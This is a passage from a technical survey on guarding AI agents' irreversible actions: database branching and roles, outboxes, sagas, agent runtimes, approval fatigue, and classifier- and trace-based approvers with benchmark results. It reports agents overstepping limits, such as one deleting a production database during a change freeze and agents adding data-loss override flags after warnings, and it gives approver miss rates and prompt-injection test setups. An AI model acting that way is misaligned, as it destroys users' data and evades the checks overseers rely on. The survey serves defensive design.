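The lock makes new logins wait until the deletion finishes, usually for less than a second. The approved list keeps the transaction from deleting accounts that became inactive overnight and that the manager never saw. `RETURNING` lists the 1,185 accounts that the database deleted, and the company should use that list for the cancellations and emails instead of the original 1,200.

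The program that runs this should check the count before it commits. A drop from 1,200 to 1,185 is plausible overnight, but a drop to 300 suggests that something else has changed, and the program should roll back and ask for confirmation. The recheck can't correct a bad definition of "inactive". If some customers use the service only through another program and never log in, the agent's query and the recheck will both count them as inactive.

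### Schema tools that can wipe a database

Many developers change a schema with a tool that compares the tables described in their code with the tables in the database. Some of these tools have commands that delete everything, which developers use to start afresh on a test machine. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, describes several in Prisma, the tool whose engineering team he leads:

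- `prisma migrate reset` wipes the database. Older versions of Prisma suggested it whenever the database was in a state they couldn't handle.
- `prisma db push` changes the database to match the code and can delete data that no longer fits. If the tool stops with a warning, the error text names the flag that overrides it, `--accept-data-loss`, and agents tend to add the flag and try again.
- Some commands use a *shadow database*, a scratch copy that Prisma wipes at the start of each run without asking. If someone enters the production database's address in the wrong field, Prisma wipes production.

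Madden mentions a case in which a request to change one schema field ended with 87 dropped tables because a settings file pointed to the production database. The agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's database at Replit also used a command of this kind. *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database* (Tianzhou, 2026) reports that the agent ran `npm run db:push` during a declared freeze on changes.

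Since version 6.15, Prisma has blocked its most destructive commands when it detects an agent, until a person consents. Prisma 8 has no reset command or shadow database. Its `db update` command lists the operations that would destroy data, and the `-y` flag approves only those operations. This limits the damage, but an agent can still approve its own deletions by adding `-y` without reading the list.

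Prisma 8 also stores a marker in each database that identifies its schema version, and a migration (a prepared schema change) runs only if the marker matches its starting version. Madden claims that this stops a migration aimed at the wrong database, but it does so only if the two databases have different versions. Just after a release, the test and production databases often have the same version, so a migration meant for testing would run on production. The marker also doesn't detect changes to the data, such as the 15 logins.

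Tianzhou, whose company Bytebase sells a gateway that checks database commands, recommends rejecting `DROP`, `TRUNCATE` and any `DELETE` without a `WHERE` clause on production databases. He points out that an ordinary sandbox can detect only a network connection to the database, so the check has to inspect the SQL. His rule would have stopped the Replit deletion, but it wouldn't stop the account-removal agent from removing the wrong 1,200 accounts, because that command has a `WHERE` clause.

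### Limiting what the agent's login can do

A branch doesn't protect the live database if the agent also has a login that can change it. Operators should give the agent a separate database role, an account with its own permissions. In the account-removal task, the agent could have full control of the branch and read-only access to production. Another program, with a role that can read the relevant tables and delete accounts, would run the approved transaction.

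In PostgreSQL, only a table's owner, the owner of its schema, or an administrator can drop the table. An administrator can't grant permission to drop it the way they grant permission to read or delete rows. An agent using any other role therefore can't drop the table, whatever tool or flags it uses. The usual mistake is to let the agent use the application's own login, which often owns every table because it also runs the migrations.

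Roles and branches deal with different mistakes. A role can block whole kinds of action, but a role that can delete accounts can delete the wrong ones. PostgreSQL's row-level security can limit a role to deleting only rows that meet a condition, such as having no recent login. Running the deletion on a branch first is a good way to check that the condition is correct.

### Previewing and rolling out a configuration change

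The agent's change to the retention setting needs similar care, although it is only one line of text. A preview would show that the setting has changed from 90 days to 30, but the approver needs to know how many records the nightly cleanup will then delete. The company can find out by making the change on a branch, running the cleanup there and counting the deleted records, provided that the cleanup affects only that database.

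Terraform, a common tool for managing cloud resources such as servers and storage, has a `plan` command that lists what it would create, change or destroy, and a separate `apply` command that makes those changes. Some edits that look minor, such as turning on encryption for an existing database on Amazon's cloud, make Terraform destroy the old resource and create a new one. An approver can catch these cases by looking for the word "replaced" in the plan.

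Terraform can apply a plan exactly as it was saved to a file, and it rejects the plan if its record of the resources has changed since then. It doesn't detect every manual change in the provider's dashboard. For a single setting, the operator can use a simpler check by saving the old value first, then writing 30 only if the current value is still 90.

A gradual rollout applies the change to a small group, such as 1% of customers, and extends it if nothing goes wrong. The wait between stages has to be long enough for the setting to have an effect. If the company starts at 3 p.m. and reaches all its customers by 5 p.m., every graph will look normal, because the cleanup doesn't run until midnight. If it waits until the next morning, a mistake affects only 1% of customers, but they still lose 60 days of records, so the company should copy their records elsewhere before the first stage.

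### Why restoring the old text may not be enough

An operator reverts a setting by putting the old text back, but this is another change, made to a system that has changed since the first one. As with a database, restoring the whole old file also removes any edits other people have made since. Even when the restored text is correct, the system may not behave as it did before.

| What happened after the change | What the old text does | What else the operator has to do |
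|---|---|---|
| A program cached the new value | The program uses the new value until its cache expires | Clear the cache and check which value the program is using |
| A service restarted and loaded the new value | The service keeps the new value in memory if it reads its settings only at startup | Restart it again, which may interrupt users |
| Terraform deleted a storage folder | Terraform creates an empty folder | Restore the files from a backup |
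| Someone replaced a key and cancelled the old one | The program tries to log in with a key that no longer works | Put the current key into the restored text |

Suppose someone notices the retention mistake at 11:50 p.m. and changes 30 back to 90. If the cleanup program refreshes its settings once an hour and last did so at 11:15, it will still delete the records at midnight. The operator should therefore stop the cleanup job before correcting the setting.

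A revert is much more likely to work if the operator delays destructive changes. The company can start using a new key but leave the old one valid for a week, or disconnect a storage folder and delete it a month later. The cleanup job could hide expired records for 30 days before deleting them. Keeping old data longer costs money, and privacy rules may limit how long the company can keep it. An old key remains a risk until someone cancels it, so a delay is unsuitable if the company is replacing the key because it leaked.

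## Holding back or compensating actions on external services

A branch lets the company try out the deletion and the retention setting, but nobody can branch a payment provider or a customer's inbox. For actions on systems like these, the operator has three choices:

| Method | What the agent gets back | What the service must offer | What remains if the operator abandons the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
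| Hold the action until commit | A notice that the call is waiting | Nothing special | Nothing |
| Reserve, then confirm | A real reservation | Reservations that expire unless someone confirms them | Nothing, though other customers couldn't have the reserved item meanwhile |
| Perform, then compensate | The final result | A refund, cancellation or correction | Fees, and whatever people did in the meantime |

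Holding back an action is the safest option, but it only works if the agent can continue without the result. For example, an agent can keep working without a reply to a farewell email, but an agent booking a trip needs to know when the flight lands before it can choose a hotel.

### The outbox and idempotency keys

If a program holds an email until it has committed the database change, a crash between the two steps leaves the change permanent and the email unsent. Sending the email first is worse, because the database change may then fail.

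A *transactional outbox* solves this by storing the email as a row in a database table, in the same transaction as the change it announces, so the commit saves both or neither. A separate program, the relay, reads the table, sends each message and marks its row as sent. arc42's *Saga Pattern*, part of a guide for software architects, warns that without an outbox, a crash at this point silently stalls the rest of the process.

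The relay can also crash after sending a message but before marking the row as sent. When it restarts, it sends the message again. An outbox therefore ensures that each request goes out at least once, and the receiving service has to recognise repeats using an idempotency key. The service stores each key with its response, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the stored response without repeating the action.

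The program should create the key once and keep it in the outbox. Computing the key from the text of the request is risky with an agent, because a language model may word the request differently on a retry. A key like `removal-7-cancel-4817`, which names the run, the action and the account, stays the same. Services usually store keys for a limited time, so a retry weeks later may count as a new request. Ordinary email has no such keys, so a relay that crashes after sending a message but before recording that it was sent will send it again.

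### Reserving and then confirming

Pardon and Pautasso (2014), in *Atomic Distributed Transactions*, describe a protocol called *try-confirm-cancel* for web services. Their example is a trip that needs seats on two airlines:

1. *Try.* The customer's program asks each airline to reserve a seat. The airline returns a web address for the booking and the time at which the reservation expires.
2. *Confirm.* If both airlines have a seat, a coordinator sends a confirmation to each booking's address, and the airlines bill the customer.
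3. *Cancel.* If one flight is full, the program cancels the other reservation. If the program crashes before confirming, both reservations expire.

Neither airline needs to know about the other, and reservations for an abandoned trip are released automatically. The airlines must accept repeated confirmations without billing twice, so the coordinator can retry after a crash.

The expiry time is also the protocol's weak point. If the coordinator confirms the first flight and then loses its connection, the second reservation may expire before it can be confirmed, and the customer has paid for half a trip. In Pardon and Pautasso's design, the coordinator then reports a conflict and lists the bookings it confirmed, and a person has to resolve it. The coordinator can reduce the risk by refusing to start when any reservation is about to expire. Human approval makes the timing harder, since a 15-minute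 reservation will expire if a manager takes an hour to answer.

Pardon and Pautasso add that none of this is necessary if no request can fail permanently. Repeating each request with an idempotency key until it succeeds is then enough. Cancelling a subscription is close to this case because a provider has little reason to refuse.

The protocol is still in use. Oracle's *Try-Confirm/Cancel Transaction Protocol* documents a current version in which reserved items return to the inventory after a cancellation. However, each service has to support the protocol, and an agent's operator can't add it to a service that someone else runs.

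### Sagas

If the agent needs a final result and the service doesn't take reservations, the agent has to act first, and the operator compensates later if necessary. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) develops this approach for long database transactions, which hold up shorter ones. A *saga* is a long transaction split into a sequence of short ones. Each commits separately, and other transactions can run in between. The database guarantees that either every step finishes or compensating transactions make up for the completed steps.

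Compensation doesn't restore the earlier state. According to *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (1990), it leaves in place later transactions that relied on the mistaken one, and guarantees only that the data are consistent afterwards. Suppose an agent wrongly credits a customer with $50 and the customer spends $30 of it. Removing the $50 makes the books balance, but leaves the customer $30 in debt for a purchase they would never have made without the mistake.

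arc42 lists several ways in which sagas fail. A compensation can itself fail, and if retries don't help, someone has to step in. An irreversible step can come too early in the sequence. Designers therefore choose a *pivot*, a step after which the saga only moves forward, and put nothing irreversible before it. A third failure involves timing: a payment request gets no answer, the program gives up and issues a refund, and then the charge goes through after all.

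A program that gets no answer from an external service can't determine whether the service acted. *Compensating Actions, Part of a Complete Breakfast with Sagas*, from Temporal, a company that makes software for running long processes, includes sample code that registers each compensation before running the step it would undo. One compensation, `putBowlAwayIfPresent`, does nothing if the bowl never came out. This handles a step whose result is unknown, but not one that takes effect late, because the compensation may run just before the bowl appears and do nothing. It is safer to find out what happened to an unanswered request before compensating for it.

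### GoEX

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal for giving agents an undo function. They argue that people can judge the result of an action more easily than the code that would produce it, so their runtime, GoEX, runs the action first and lets the user keep or reverse it. They concede that checking the process may be better for something like an audit report.

When an agent calls a web service, GoEX looks up the reverse call in a table. If the table has no entry, a language model writes one, and the table then records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues accept that the model can be "wrong at most once" for each kind of call. That may be tolerable for a Slack message, but one failed undo of a production deletion is a disaster. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and limit the agent to the calls in it. They need to check that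 each entry reverses only the original action, because a call meant to delete one sent message may accept a number of messages to delete.

For databases, GoEX offers two methods. The first keeps a transaction open until the user decides whether to commit it, which has the usual drawbacks of long transactions. The second commits the transaction immediately and has a language model write a reverse operation from the original command and the table structure. GoEX tests the command and its reverse on a small sample database that the model also writes.

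In the account-removal task, the model-written method can't restore the 1,200 rows unless something copied them first, because the command and the table structure don't include their contents. The test could still pass, since the model has the contents of its own sample.

For actions that can't be undone, such as sending email, GoEX limits what the agent can reach, which Patil and colleagues call damage confinement. It searches the user's request for the names of services and supplies only the matching keys. An agent asked to send a Slack message can't access the user's bank account, though it can still send the wrong Slack message. Patil and colleagues describe the design but don't measure how often GoEX succeeds in undoing actions.

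### When Atomix releases an effect

The Atomix runtime combines holding and compensating by running reversible calls immediately and holding irreversible ones until commit. Developers connect each tool through an adapter, a short piece of code that specifies the call's effect class, the resources it touches, an idempotency key and any compensating action.

Before Atomix releases a held email, it has to establish that the agent has finished the work the email belongs to, and that no earlier work can still change the facts behind it. A transaction goes through four stages:

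1. *Open.* The transaction receives an *epoch*, a number from a counter that only goes up. Atomix records every resource that the agent reads or affects.
2. *Seal.* Once all the agent's calls have returned, the orchestrator (the program that coordinates the agents) seals the transaction. If another read or effect arrives after that, Atomix aborts the transaction.
3. *Wait.* Each resource r has a *frontier*, a number that marks how far earlier work on it has finished. The orchestrator can raise the frontier to a value e only when every transaction that touches r and has an epoch below e has committed or aborted.
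4. *Settle.* Atomix checks whether anything the agent read has changed since. If so, it aborts the transaction and schedules a retry. Otherwise it releases the held effects.

The rule for leaving the third stage is that a transaction T can commit only if

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T has read or affected,

where e(T) is the highest epoch recorded in T.

Suppose a billing agent starts renewing account 4817's subscription in a transaction with epoch 9. The account-removal agent then opens a transaction with epoch 12 to cancel the same subscription and email the customer. The company has classed both actions as irreversible, so Atomix holds them. The removal agent finishes first, but its transaction has to wait because the subscription's frontier is still 9, below 12.

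When the renewal commits, the orchestrator raises the frontier to 12. The commit rule now allows the removal, but the subscription has changed since the removal agent read it, so Atomix discards the cancellation and the email. The agent then starts again using the renewed subscription. If the agent had been removing account 5002 instead, it wouldn't have had to wait for this renewal, because each resource has its own frontier.

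All of this depends on the orchestrator raising the frontier at the right time. When Mohammadi and colleagues tested an orchestrator that raised it too early, all 200 transactions committed out of order. When they tested one that never raised it, all 200 stayed blocked. An agent that hangs can therefore block every other agent working on the same resource until the orchestrator stops waiting for it.

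### How Atomix compares with older methods

Mohammadi and colleagues evaluated Atomix themselves, comparing it with simplified versions of older methods that they built into the same test program. A low score for one of these versions doesn't necessarily mean that a mature product would do badly. The main test of recovery used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. At the highest setting, each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, such as a timeout, a duplicate delivery or a lost reply after the action had taken effect. A task counted as a clean success only if the agent completed it and left no duplicates or half-finished changes.

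The table gives results from three of the tests. The combined test in the last column had four agents competing for two orders, with faults and an irreversible confirmation message at the end.

| Method | Clean τ-bench tasks, 30% faults | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 | Clean combined runs, 30% faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% | 0 | 65% |
| Checkpoint replay (restore the agent's saved state and repeat) | 53% | 200 | 25% |
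| Try-confirm-cancel | 3% | 0 | 63% |
| Locks with a log and rollback | 3% | 0 | 24% |
| Saga | 7% | 400 | 24% |
| Recheck for changes, then write or retry | 7% | Not tested | 62% |
| One lock for the whole workflow | Not tested | Not tested | 62% |
| No protection | 0% | 500 | 17% |

On τ-bench, Atomix and checkpoint replay differ by one task out of 30. A larger comparison with 114 attempts and 10% faults was also a statistical tie, at 59% and 54%. Atomix's lead over the other methods is also smaller on some benchmarks. At the same 30% fault rate, Atomix scored 57% on WebArena, a set of website tasks, and 37% on OSWorld, which tests desktop software, while locks with a log and rollback scored 48% and 32%.

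The gap also shrank when faults came in bursts of three instead of independently. Atomix then completed 20 of 30 τ-bench tasks cleanly, compared with 18 for an agent with no protection. Real faults often come in bursts, since a service that is down tends to stay down. Mohammadi and colleagues describe the 30% rate as a stress test, so an operator with occasional outages may see little improvement in task success.

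The email test more strongly supports holding irreversible actions. The agent queued an email, and the transaction then failed because of a tool error, a discarded plan, outdated data, a veto or a timeout, with 100 trials for each cause. Atomix sent none of the 500 emails. Sagas sent 400 because they act first and can't compensate for an email, and checkpoint replay sent 200 because it repeated calls after errors and timeouts. Every method delivered all 500 emails in a parallel set of trials where sending was correct. The 300 messages that Atomix released because of a wrong label were also from this test.

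Try-confirm-cancel and the lock-based method also sent no invalid emails, but they need more code for each tool, about 50 and 30 lines against 17 for Atomix. Each method also needs a transaction manager, written once, which took 115 lines for try-confirm-cancel, 168 for the lock-based method and 500 for Atomix. For the prototype's 20 tools, the totals are about 1,115, 768 and 840 lines, so the lock-based method needs the least code. Atomix needs the least only with 26 or more tools.

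In another test, four agents worked on the same order, some trying to cancel it and others to change its address. With no protection, or with a lock that covered only one call at a time, the agents made about five conflicting changes per run. With Atomix, they made none in 100 runs. One lock for the whole workflow also prevented every conflict, but agents waited an average of 112 milliseconds, and they waited even when working on different orders. The delay grows when an agent uses a real language model, because the other agents have to wait while the model is generating a response.

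Rechecking for changes before each write prevented the conflicts too, without waiting, but it rejected about three changes per run with a real model. Mohammadi and colleagues count no rejections for Atomix, but Atomix also aborts and retries work based on outdated data, so it's unclear how much less effort it wastes.

In the test of parallel plans, an agent tried up to 16 plans at once and kept one. Atomix and the lock-based method left nothing behind from the discarded plans. Sagas, rechecking and try-confirm-cancel, which the researchers had connected only to the database for this test, sent one email for every discarded plan, or 3,000 emails over 200 trials with 16 plans. Try-confirm-cancel had sent no invalid emails when the email tool was also connected, so the result mainly shows what happens when a developer forgets to connect a tool.

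Atomix depends just as much on its adapters. When the researchers made the descriptions of resources too narrow, conflicts got through in 66 of 200 trials. This mistake is easy to make because one resource can have several names, and a change to a folder also affects the files in it. Comparing names as plain text missed 12 of 28 real conflicts, while the method Atomix uses missed none.

Four methods were statistically tied in the combined test, so the case for Atomix depends on waiting time, rejected work and code per tool. Atomix also doesn't check whether an action makes sense. In one test, it committed all 22 invalid actions, and it stopped them only after the researchers added a separate check before commit.

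### Cordon

Cordon, the runtime by Chen and colleagues, includes checks of this kind. In their example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain an API key, summarises them, writes a note about the repair and prepares a Slack message for the team. Each call is reasonable on its own, but together they may post the key to Slack. A filter that looks only at the message can miss the key if the agent has encoded it or split it up.

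Cordon treats the whole task as one transaction and keeps three things until the end:

- *Shadow state* is a private view of the files. The agent sees its own changes there, and nobody else does.
- The *effect outbox* contains the external actions that are waiting. Each entry gives the destination, the content, the approval status, an idempotency key and whether Cordon has released it.
- The *lineage* is a record of which earlier results each new result, file change or message derives from. In the example, it leads from the log to the summary to the Slack message.

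Before committing, Cordon checks all three together against a set of rules. One rule forbids any path from a secret to an unauthorised destination. Another limits an approval to a particular action, destination and period, so permission to post one message doesn't let the agent post a different one. If the task passes, Cordon makes the file changes permanent and releases the approved entries. Otherwise it discards everything.

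As with the version check in speculative execution, the runtime can't determine which results the model used. If it linked the Slack message to everything the agent had read, it would block many harmless messages.

Before it commits, Cordon saves a list of the changes and held actions so that it can finish or reverse the file changes after a crash. A person has to review any command that was only partly finished. Cordon doesn't resend an external action without evidence that the first attempt failed.

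Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, and it stopped all of them before commit. An agent with no protection completed the harmful action in all 45. Adapted versions of existing defences, such as prompt filters, sandboxes and output scanners, stopped 14, missed 26 and detected 5 only after the harm had occurred.

These figures come from Cordon's developers, who also built the workflows. They combined nine types of defence with five types of risk, including hidden writes to sensitive files, leaks of secrets and mass deletions. The 14 is a total for nine defences that each faced five cases, and an operator who used several defences together might stop more. Cordon also has an advantage because its own rules defined what counted as a violation. The test is good evidence that harm can be spread over several harmless-looking calls, but weaker evidence of how Cordon would handle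 risks its developers didn't think of.

Cordon didn't seem to interfere with ordinary work. The agent succeeded in 90% of selected τ-bench tasks with Cordon and 87.5% without it. It succeeded in all the tested tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line problems, either way. In the risky workflows, a task took 31 seconds on average when someone approved every request, compared with 26 seconds for an agent with no protection.

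In the account-removal task, Cordon's limit on mass deletions would probably stop the agent until someone reviewed the 1,200 rows. The lineage would show that the emails came from the same list, but neither the limit nor the lineage would show that the agent had misunderstood "inactive".

### Why two services can't commit together

Suppose the approver accepts the plan, and the runtime is holding a cancellation for the payment provider and an email for the mail service. It has to send these as separate requests, and whichever goes first, the other can still fail permanently. Sending both at once doesn't prevent one from failing. Checking beforehand that both services are working doesn't help much, because either can fail just after the check.

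A database avoids this problem when it moves money between two accounts, because a single commit record determines whether both changes take effect. The payment provider and the mail service share no such record. They could coordinate through *two-phase commit*, in which each service first guarantees that it can carry out its part and then waits for a coordinator's decision. But both would have to support this protocol and maintain their guarantees until the decision arrived. Try-confirm-cancel uses reservations that expire, so one service may confirm its part after the other's reservation has expired.

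Mohammadi and colleagues say that no runtime can solve this from the outside. Atomix releases held effects one after another and retries a failed effect a limited number of times. If the retries fail, it stops and records which effects it released.

The risk grows with the number of effects in a transaction. Let f be the chance that a release fails permanently and n the number of effects. If the runtime stops at the first failure, a partial release happens when the first effect succeeds and a later one fails. If failures are independent, the probability is

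P = (1 − f) − (1 − f)^n

With f at 0.1%, P is about 0.1% for two effects but 69% for 1,185 cancellations, so putting all the cancellations into one transaction would be a mistake. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend using the smallest unit whose effects belong together, which in this task is a single account. A failure then leaves one account half-finished, and the others can go ahead or wait.

### When the provider fails after 400 cancellations

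In the previous section's version of the task, the company deleted 1,185 accounts in one short transaction. It shouldn't call the payment provider inside that transaction. At a fifth of a second per call, the cancellations would take about four minutes, and the lock on the login table would keep every customer from logging in during that time.

The transaction should fill an outbox instead. The outbox also has to save each customer's email address and subscription number, because the deletion removes them from the accounts table. In PostgreSQL, this statement could replace the earlier `DELETE`:

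```sql
WITH removed AS (
  DELETE FROM accounts a
  USING approved_removals r
  WHERE a.id = r.id
    -- add the same login check as before
  RETURNING a.id, a.subscription_id, a.email)
INSERT INTO outbox (key, subscription_id, email, status)
SELECT 'removal-7-cancel-' || id, subscription_id, email, 'waiting'
FROM removed;
```

After the commit, the relay cancels the subscriptions one at a time. The provider confirms 400 cancellations, then stops responding with one more request unanswered.

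| Accounts | Database row | Subscription | Farewell email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | Deleted | Cancelled | The relay can send it |
| 1 | Deleted | Unknown | Wait |
| 784 | Deleted | Still active | Wait |

If the removal was correct, the company should finish the cancellations. The relay pauses, then retries with the same keys when the provider recovers. It can retry the unanswered request like any other, because the provider will either carry it out or recognise the key and not repeat it. Each email is sent only after its cancellation succeeds, so no customer is told that a subscription has ended while the provider is still charging for it.

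Rolling back would mean restoring 1,185 rows and setting up 400 new subscriptions, and an outage at the provider is a poor reason to reverse 400 correct cancellations. A saga that covered the whole batch would still roll it back if its rule was to compensate after any failure. Atomix would do the same if the company had put the batch into one transaction and classed the cancellations as reversible.

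But if someone uses the pause to check the list and finds that the agent chose the wrong accounts, the company should first stop the relay, since the provider could recover at any moment and the relay would carry on cancelling. Next it should find out what happened to the unanswered request. Then it can delete the 784 waiting entries, restore the rows and withdraw any of the 400 cancellations that haven't taken effect yet. Holding all the emails for a day after the last cancellation would leave time to discover such a mistake, but customers would be told a day late.

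Going forward also has a drawback, because up to 785 customers have an active subscription and no account while the provider is down, much like the PocketOS customers whom Stripe continued to bill. Anyone whose billing date falls during the outage may pay for a deleted account, and the company will owe them a refund. The company can avoid this by using the first transaction to mark the accounts as closing, and deleting each row only after the provider confirms the cancellation. If a customer with a closing account logs in during the outage, the company can then remove that account's entry from the outbox and leave the subscription active.

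## Deciding whether to make a change permanent

A private copy only postpones the decision about whether to keep a change. The person, rule set or model that makes this decision needs more information than the command itself. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes the same command, `make clean && make`, in two projects. Each project has a file, called the Makefile, that defines what `clean` does. In one project it deletes the `build` folder, which the second half of the command recreates, but in the other it deletes the source code and the Git history.

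An approver who reads only the command can't tell the two projects apart. A list of the deleted files would settle this example, but in general the approver also has to know what the user authorised, since deleting the source code is correct if the user asked for it. The four common methods differ in what they give the approver to work with:

| Method | What the approver receives | When it decides | How it tends to fail |
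|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a person each time | Usually the raw command | Before the command runs | People stop reading the requests |
| Rules on command text | The wording of the command | Before the command runs | Another wording has the same effect |
| A model that reads the command | The command, often with the user's request | Before the command runs | The harm is in a file that the command runs |
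| Review of observed effects | What the command did to a private copy | After the trial run, before commit | The approver misjudges what the user wanted |

### Why people approve almost everything

Users accept 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. Most of the commands are harmless and deserve approval, so these high rates are not proof that users are careless.

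In a more telling experiment from the newer post, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers were working in a test environment and had nothing to lose, so people guarding their own database would probably do better. Anthropic was also using the result to justify a change to its product. Still, the gap is very large, and the testers refused only six commands that the classifier had allowed, so adding their review to the classifier's would have raised the total blocked from 937 to 943.

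Developers report similar habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from *Shall We Approve?*, surveyed 203 developers about seven kinds of agent action, such as running destructive commands and reading secrets. Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one kind without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so being careful about code doesn't seem to carry over to actions. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%). This may be because they had more experience with agents, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used them.

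Letting users write the rules in advance may not help. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The rules that users wrote blocked fewer unauthorised actions than either approving each action or leaving the decision to a model. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, also warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so a tool shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference. Among Claude Code users, 62% have either switched off its permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

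People reject an agent's proposals more often when they have something to read. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests, though many of the plan rejections probably mean that the user wanted different work, not that they spotted a danger. In the survey, developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line lists of what changed, were less likely to approve destructive commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most commercial prompts show diffs only for file edits, and typically show a shell command as a single raw line.

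### What a model can judge from the command

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier model replaces most approval prompts. Read-only tools and edits inside the project folder run without a check. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and most other actions, using the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. It also doesn't receive the results of earlier calls, where an attacker could hide instructions.

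A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reasons about what the first one flagged. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary calls by its employees and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted:

| Stage | Ordinary calls blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

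With only 52 actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The August post reports that the classifier missed 11% of the commands in the tester experiment and 7% of a set of synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, down from 12% before Anthropic made improvements. These are different sets of actions from the original 52, so the results don't show that the 17% miss rate has fallen.

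In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history. A better list of effects wouldn't fix this kind of mistake.

Many people now rely on this classifier without having chosen it. Auto mode became the default on several paid plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, while scripted sessions run with `claude -p` started in manual mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

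### How CAPER decides

CAPER, the system that Wu and colleagues built, gives the approver the effects of a command instead of only its text. For each shell command, it does the following:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off, while a tracing tool records which files the command reads and changes, which programs it starts and which connections it attempts. The agent doesn't receive the output yet.
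3. It condenses the record into a short effects report. The report lists changed files, with the old and new text if they are small, along with any credentials the command read and any connections it attempted. It also states what it leaves out.
4. A separate language model receives the user's request, the conversation, the command and the report. It answers "allow" or "block" and gives a reason.
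5. If the answer is "allow", CAPER keeps the changes and hands the output to the agent. If it is "block", CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, so that the agent can try something safer.

An allowed command runs only once, so CAPER keeps exactly what the approver judged. The report is short because it leaves out routine activity, such as loading system libraries, which makes up most of a raw trace. The median report was 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the trace.

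In one test, a user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`. The command also dropped three tables, and auto mode allowed it. CAPER's report showed the database file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the approver blocked the command because it had destroyed data with no backup. The agent then read the migration script, backed up the database and ran only the migration part.

### Results on SABER and YoloFS-Ext

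Wu and colleagues used two sets of tasks. One is *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which places agents in small software projects where ordinary requests can go wrong. In some tasks, an attacker has planted instructions in a file. In others, the agent can choose between methods, some of them reckless, such as resetting a whole database to fix one table. In still others, a note in the project indicates that the requested action would do damage. SABER scores the commands the agent ran and the changes they made, as well as its answers. Wu and colleagues used the 682 of its 716 tasks that need only a shell.

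The second set, YoloFS-Ext, is built from the hidden-damage tasks of YoloFS, the filesystem that stages an agent's changes for review. In each of YoloFS-Ext's 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool that also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. Each task has a harmless twin with the same request and command, and only the tool's code differs. An approver that blocks the twin's command has made a mistake.

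| Approver | SABER: harmed | SABER: completed without harm | YoloFS-Ext: harmed | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | – |
| CARE (rules, with a model for unclear cases) | 15.0% | 47.9% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Three general safety models | 16.0–18.8% | 44.7–53.1% | 62.7–94.1% | 0–15.7% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 54.1% | 35.3% | Never blocks |
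| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The fairest comparison is between auto mode and CAPER inside Claude Code, because both used the same agent and the same approver model. CAPER reduced harm by about a third on SABER and by almost nine tenths on YoloFS-Ext. The approver model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the auto mode figures are for Anthropic's method, not the product Anthropic sells.

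Auto mode blocked the harmful command in only 3.9% of the dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks, far below the 89% in Anthropic's experiment. The results probably differ because Anthropic's testers and classifier received a command that was visibly dangerous, while YoloFS-Ext hides the damage inside a tool with a harmless name. A model that reads commands can be good at catching visible danger and still miss nearly all of the hidden kind.

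On SABER's tasks about destroying data, which matter for shared databases, CAPER did no better than auto mode. Harm occurred in 14.3% of these tasks with CAPER and 13.0% with auto mode, a difference of about one task. Perhaps this is because the deletion is often explicit in the command, so the hard part is judging whether the user wanted it, which a trace can't show. The SABER average obscures this result because CAPER did much better on leaks of information (4.3% of tasks harmed against 18.5%) and on code tampering (2.6% against 17.5%).

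Wu and colleagues corrected SABER's automatic judge before they calculated these rates. For example, the judge had counted a text search for "scp" as running the file-transfer program of that name. The corrections lowered every system's rate. With the original judge, CAPER's rate was 9.0% (12.2% inside Claude Code), and the lowest among the other systems was auto mode's 16.0%.

### Predicted and observed effects

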